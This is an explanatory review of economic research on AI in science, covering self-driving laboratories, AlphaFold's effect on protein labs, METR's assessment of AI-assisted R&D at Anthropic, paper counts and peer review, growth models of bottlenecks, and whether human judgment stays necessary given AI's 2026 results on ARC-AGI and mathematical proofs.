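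The other is data. A company that tests an unpromising region of the search space bears the whole cost, but everyone who later trains a model on the results benefits, so companies explore too little. A subsidy for exploratory tests and rewards for publishing failures would help correct this. Agrawal and colleagues also urged companies to join data-sharing networks. The model includes no estimate of how large any of these subsidies should be.

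### What self-driving laboratories have achieved

By 2025, self-driving laboratories had become common in materials science and chemistry, less than a decade after the first one for materials research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery, and lists later uses in catalysis, protein engineering and process development. Researchers increasingly operate the equipment through language models that can read protocols and control laboratory software.

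*Infrastructure First* (2026) cites one such laboratory that made more than two target materials a day with little human help, and another that could form up to 6,048 thin films a day, or one every 14 seconds on average. A chemist working by hand rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day, but these are different kinds of work, and a film is much simpler to make than a new compound. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting throughput also state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and what failed attempts cost. Those details matter for the economic argument too, because the benefit of testing in sequence depends on how long it takes for one film's result to influence the choice of the next.

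A more useful measure is the number of experiments a laboratory saves. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons and found that algorithms typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the alternative to reach a given result. The alternative was most often choosing experiments at random. After 60 random experiments, there is an even chance that the best result so far is in about the top 1% of all possible results. With a sixfold saving, the algorithm reaches that point in ten. The saving tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust, which is consistent with prediction being most valuable in large search spaces.

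This is good evidence that prediction improves on blind search, but Agrawal and colleagues' model compares AI with the ranking a scientist already has. Adesiji and colleagues called human-directed sampling the state of the art outside self-driving laboratories, yet few studies compared algorithms with it. Most studies also tested algorithms on tables of old results rather than running new experiments. In one that did run new experiments, an algorithm limited to 85 sets of manufacturing conditions found four times as many good films of perovskite, a solar-cell material, as a method that spread its choices evenly. That comparison counts experiments and successes, but not the time and money spent on building the laboratory.

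### How laboratories responded to AlphaFold

Protein science offers a test of whether cheap prediction reorganises existing laboratories. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic groups that had entered the CASP competition, where AlphaFold first outperformed them in 2018. He expected each group's response to depend on the expertise of its head, and the results supported this. Heads with broad expertise shrank their groups and shifted them towards generalists, while specialist heads expanded theirs and hired more computer scientists.

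These groups predicted protein structures themselves, so AlphaFold competed directly with their work. Many of the specialists invested further in computation, although the simple account of substitutes implies that all of them would shrink or move on. The study supports the claim in *Power and Prediction* that managers' judgment shapes how an organisation adapts, but it does not show that cheap predictions led laboratories to expand their testing.

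When AlphaFold2's predictions were released in July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which scientists determined structures by experiment hardly changed. A predicted structure can replace an experiment whose only purpose was to find the shape, but it can also make other experiments easier, such as those that show how a drug sits inside the protein. These two effects may have cancelled out, or laboratories may have carried on as before. The steady rate fits either explanation, but it gives no sign of the surge in testing that the flywheel would produce.

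### AI research as a fast-testing field

AI research is unusually well suited to fast, sequential testing. Many tests are short runs of code, and one company often controls the models, the computers and the researchers' working methods, so it can redesign the whole process without waiting for a funding agency or a supplier.

One experiment shows how such testing can combine both arrangements. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents proposed changes to how small AI models are trained, tested each change in a short trial, and used the results to choose the next. One agent completed 2.26 trials an hour. Ten specialised agents working in parallel completed 18.15, about 80% of ten times the single-agent rate. The agents shared their results, so each could learn from a new trial about every three minutes. The experiment depended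 on keeping trials short, which is harder when a change can be evaluated only in a large and expensive training run.

The best evidence for a company as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use and staffing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

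The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also can't be compared with a similar company that didn't use AI assistance, so estimating how much of the change is due to AI requires judgment about the other causes. Still, METR measured how much the product improved, which is closer to measuring discovery than counting experiments or papers.

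METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine that conclusion closely because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's finding fits the model's prediction for a field with fast tests and clear objectives. It provides little evidence about fields where each test requires a clinical trial or a new material.

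### More papers, and who checks them

Researchers have mostly measured AI's effect on science as a whole by counting papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%.

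Much of the threefold difference could reflect who adopts AI. Scientists with large teams, ample funding and good data may be more likely both to use it and to publish often. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, examined only the use of language models in writing and found that authors' output rose by 36% to 60% across three preprint servers. Following authors over time removes fixed differences between them, but authors may start using a language model when they have several papers to write up.

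The search model plausibly explains the narrowing of topics. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who want to use it have a reason to move towards well-studied problems. Each may gain while science as a whole explores less. But Sun, Choi and Yin, in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the release of AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment and found evidence that AI can widen the frontier in structural biology. Unlike a tool that needs each user to bring abundant data, AlphaFold2 supplied predictions for proteins that few people had studied, which made it easier to start work on them.

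Even if scientists really are writing more papers, they may not be making more discoveries. A language model can help a scientist write a paper faster without improving the idea or the experiment, and a scientist can split one finding across several papers. Preprints also appear before peer review, so an increase in preprints only shows that there are more possible discoveries that still have to be checked.

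Peer review then becomes a bottleneck of the kind that *Superhuman Science* described. Suppose reviewers receive 100 papers, of which 20 are sound, and misjudge 10% of the papers in each group. They accept 18 sound papers and 8 unsound ones. If submissions rise to 150 with the same share of sound work, and hurried reviewers now misjudge 20%, they accept 24 of each. The number of published papers rises by 85%, but the number of sound ones rises by only a third, and half of the published papers are unsound. Reviewers also have less to go on when deciding which papers deserve their time, because polished, complex writing has become an unreliable sign of quality, as Kusumegi and colleagues found.

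## 2025 and 2026: Whether human judgment stays necessary

A central question for the prediction account is what scientists still contribute if AI can rank molecules, choose experiments and draft papers. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues answered that scientists contribute judgment. They modelled the whole research process, from the first question to the last test, to show where judgment enters.

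### Four stages multiplied together

The model divides research into four stages and gives each a measure of productivity:

- **Question:** α is the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period.
- **Idea:** β*A* is the chance that the team then finds a usable idea, where *A* is the stock of existing ideas.
- **Design:** γ is the chance that a design proposed by an AI model passes its test.
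- **Test:** δ is the number of tests one scientist can run in a period.

Multiplying the four gives discoveries per scientist. Dividing that by *A* gives αβγδ, which is research productivity as Bloom and his co-authors measure it.

Suppose a team looking for drugs has a 50% chance of finding a question each month and a 20% chance of then finding an idea. One design in a hundred works, so finding a working design takes 100 tests on average. Each scientist can run two tests a month, so the team needs 50 scientists to find one within the month. The team then makes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 discoveries a month, or 0.002 per scientist.

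If AI raises the success rate of designs to one in ten, five scientists can do the testing. The team still makes 0.1 discoveries a month because it doesn't find questions and ideas any faster, but each scientist is ten times as productive. The other 45 scientists can form nine new teams. Total discoveries then rise tenfold, if the new teams find good questions and ideas as easily as the first one did.

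Agrawal and colleagues expected the largest gains in design, because a model can learn from the test results of many earlier molecules, while people have little intuition about billions of possible compounds. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, assessed more than two million possible crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as stable. A model has fewer precedents to learn from when the task is to develop a new theory. For the same reason, they expected more from AI in biology, which has abundant data, than in theoretical physics.

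The gains also depend on how many scientists can use the tools. In a companion model, better AI lets trained scientists use it for more tasks, so the same advance adds more in a field where more scientists are trained. If AI doubled a trained scientist's output, a field with 10% trained would produce 10% more, and a field with 50% trained would produce 50% more. Adoption was still low in 2024. Trišović and colleagues, whom the chapter cites, found that about 0.9% of papers used foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), and that the median model scientists adopted was 26 times smaller than the median model released that year.

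### When one slow stage limits the rest

The chapter warns that a bottleneck in any stage can hold back research, but its formula represents bottlenecks poorly because it multiplies the stages together. A hundredfold gain in one stage raises the total a hundredfold, however slow the other stages are. Gains in α, β*A* and γ are capped because these terms are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, but the cap can be very loose. In the drug example, γ starts at 1%, so better designs can raise productivity by a factor of 100 at most. The formula sets no upper limit on δ.

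Adding up the time each stage takes gives a different answer. If testing takes half the time needed for a discovery, making every other stage a hundred times faster multiplies output by 1.98, and even making those stages instantaneous only doubles it.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a growth model on this principle. They combine the outputs of many tasks, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, as follows:

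total output = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …), which is equivalent to adding up the time each task takes. Two tasks with outputs of 10 then give a total of 5, and an unlimited amount of the first raises the total only to 10. Below σ = 1, total output cannot exceed that of the scarcest task. As σ approaches 1, a weighted version of the formula becomes a product, and this ceiling disappears. How much AI can do for research therefore depends heavily on σ, but *AI in Science* assumes a product without estimating how well one stage can compensate for another.

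Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data. They calculated that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have had 87% less productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. In their simulations of the future, automation produces ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, after the last tasks that depend on people have been automated.

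These figures are provisional. In an earlier version, which *AI in Science* cites, output was only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks.

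Charles Jones puts a 50% limit on the gain in output from automating all cognitive work. If that work is a third of the economy and becomes free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of work that people must still do. This example is similar to Agrawal and colleagues' view of judgment, but in Jones's account the human task limits the gain from AI.

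In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which task qualities multiply, so that one bad component spoils the whole. Multiplying qualities can represent bottlenecks if people have a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The best result is 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 4, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other, and the result is 4 × 10 = 40, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Automation can therefore raise the value of the remaining human work, and people's pay, as long as some human work remains.

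Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is more doubtful about the near term. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu excluded changes to the process of science from his estimate because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He wrote this knowing about AlphaFold and DeepMind's new crystal structures. His figures therefore cover what AI might do for existing tasks, and the calculation does not support his separate forecast about science.

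### A wider definition of judgment

In 2018, judgment meant working out how much each possible outcome is worth. *AI in Science* defines it as the ability to recognise and evaluate how actual and possible states of the world matter, practically and morally. This ability includes being sensitive to context, weighing conflicting aims, understanding how people would feel about an outcome, forming hypotheses about causes, and drawing analogies.

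The wider definition suits science better, because a chemist needs more than a list of payoffs. Richard Robson shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the idea behind metal-organic frameworks. He drew on an analogy with the structure of diamond, and that analogy opened up the vast set of materials that the carbon-capture project later searched.

But the change also makes judgment harder to distinguish from prediction. In the broad sense of producing missing information, prediction includes guessing the cause of a surprising result. Better prediction may therefore directly replace part of judgment under the 2026 definition, whereas under the 2018 definition a machine could predict very well and still lack information about what people value.

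Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will stay necessary for about ten years, but they do not rule out AI acquiring it. They acknowledge a counterargument based on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. This claim helps explain why early AI, built from rules that experts could state, was disappointing. A system that learns from examples does not need stated rules, so unspoken knowledge may not be a barrier to it. In support of their assumption, they cite Polanyi's view that discovery depends on a scientist's personal obsession with a problem, and Einstein's report that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Both are reasons to think that a model trained mainly on text might lack something, but neither is proof that it does.

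### The assumption against the results of 2026

ARC, a set of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is the chapter's main example of judgment that is hard for AI. A solver sees two or three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Agrawal and colleagues called this a typical case of abduction, or forming a hypothesis that would explain the facts. By January 2026 the best AI systems had reached 54.2% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, compared with 60% for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow but persist across the many domains where people use judgment.

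By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces fixed puzzles with interactive environments. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra has since scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes.

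AI overtook people on the chapter's own example within a year of the chapter's final edit. This does not refute the chapter's broader claim, because a puzzle comes with a question, a few relevant examples and one right answer, and a research problem may have none of these. The chapter also describes a harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

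Mathematics is a closer comparison because AI has done original research there. The chapter predicted that a human researcher would remain the "primary architect" of a proof, supplying the intuition that guides the AI. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the work.

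In December, Anthropic published a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a Claude model found a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

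In these cases, AI supplied both the idea and the design, in the four-stage model's terms. The assumption that people must supply the central intuition was already wrong for some important proofs in the year the chapter came out.

Neither result shows that AI can choose good questions, since mathematicians had posed both problems long before. Other work suggests that AI can at least help people choose them. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm on photographs of defendants and judges' decisions about whether to detain them before trial. The algorithm altered each photograph to make release more likely, and people then described what had changed. They named how well-groomed the person looked, which was unsurprising, and how full-faced, which researchers would probably not have noticed unaided. Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan developed a method that searches for cases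 in which an economic theory fails. With both methods, people still chose the subject or theory and decided which findings deserved further study.

Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Software such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so a model can try many ideas and quickly discard the wrong ones. A proposed drug needs experiments, and an organisation that adopts an AI's plan needs pilots and audits to find out whether it works, as Agrawal and Gans wrote in an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). This explains why the mathematical results may not carry over quickly to other fields. The need for such tests is better evidence that testing complements prediction than that human judgment does, because a robot can run many of the tests.

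The case for human judgment is stronger when it comes to deciding what a result is worth. Whether to develop a drug for a rare disease or a common one depends on what people care about, and even if an AI predicted their preferences perfectly, that would not settle who should have the authority to decide. But this is mostly judgment in the narrow sense used in 2018.

### Spotting opportunities and valuing outcomes

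*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, divides judgment into two kinds. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see that something could be improved. Payoff judgment, which comes from their 2018 work, is the ability to know what to do once the facts are clear. Carrying out an improvement also takes skill, and cognitive tools such as AI substitute for that skill.

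In the simplest version of their model, a worker spots an opportunity with probability *g*, gains *M* from acting on it, and then looks for another. The process ends when the worker fails to spot one, so the worker's expected total gain is *gM*/(1 − *g*). Suppose a tool doubles *M* from 1 to 2. The expected total rises from 1 to 2 for a worker with *g* = 0.5, and from 9 to 18 for a worker with *g* = 0.9. The tool is worth nine times as much to the second worker because that worker uses it more often.

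Payoff judgment is a less certain complement to AI, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and could reach 90% by using AI and working as hard as before. If the doctor works less hard and accuracy still rises above 80%, the AI is worth more to doctors who know how to treat what they find than to doctors who don't. If accuracy falls to 75%, the AI may still be worth using for the effort it saves, but it is worth less to the doctors who know how to treat what they find, because they make better use of accurate diagnoses.

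Agrawal and colleagues concluded that opportunity judgment always complements cognitive tools, but the result depends on the tools leaving *g* unchanged. If AI raised every worker's *g* to 0.9 and doubled *M*, the first worker, who has less opportunity judgment, would gain 17 and the second only 9. The AI agents that proposed their own changes to training recipes were already spotting opportunities, at least in a narrow field.

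Evidence that people with better judgment gain more from AI is limited. Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool made weaker debaters' arguments clearer and improved stronger debaters' rhetoric and rebuttals. Agrawal and colleagues interpreted clarity as skill in carrying out the task, and rhetoric and rebuttal as judgment, but the experiment did not measure judgment separately.

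In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings of a study that had seemed to provide much better evidence, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in 2024 that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a materials laboratory and did little for the bottom third. He attributed the difference to the scientists' ability to judge the AI's suggestions. *AI in Science* does not cite the study.

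Scientists who rely on AI may also develop less judgment, even if judgment remains valuable. The chapter discusses a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which accurate AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning. Individual learning also adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares, so that knowledge can eventually collapse when people learn less.

### Where human experts would go

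In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb asked what human experts would do if AI systems as capable as geniuses became abundant. In their model, each question lies at some distance from something already known. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, so the value of their answers falls steadily with distance and reaches zero at a distance *q*. Geniuses work out each answer afresh, and their answers are worth 1 minus a cost that rises with the square of the distance.

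The table shows an example with *q* = 0.4, in which AI's costs are twice a human genius's.

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | AI | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Without AI, a manager with few geniuses would assign them to questions at a distance of about 0.4 from existing knowledge, where routine workers become useless and a genius adds the most. Once AI is in unlimited supply, a human genius adds only 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 but 0.25 at 0.5, so human geniuses move to the most distant questions. In the long run, AI also replaces all the routine workers, since it does at least as well as they do at every distance.

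The move to the frontier depends on the assumption that AI is no more efficient than human geniuses. If AI's costs were half those of human geniuses, its answers would be worth 0.875 at a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a human's. AI's advantage would be greatest on the most novel questions, and a manager with an unlimited supply of AI would assign it every question. The proofs of 2026 make the assumption doubtful in mathematics, although they do not measure the costs.

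Garicano (2025), commenting on the paper in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, observed that evidence on the displacement of routine workers is mixed. In American payroll data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after generative AI spread. But Iscenko and Millet pointed out that job postings for exposed roles had started to fall in early 2022, as interest rates rose and about six months before generative AI's public release. Neither study specifically covered laboratories, where graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the routine work.
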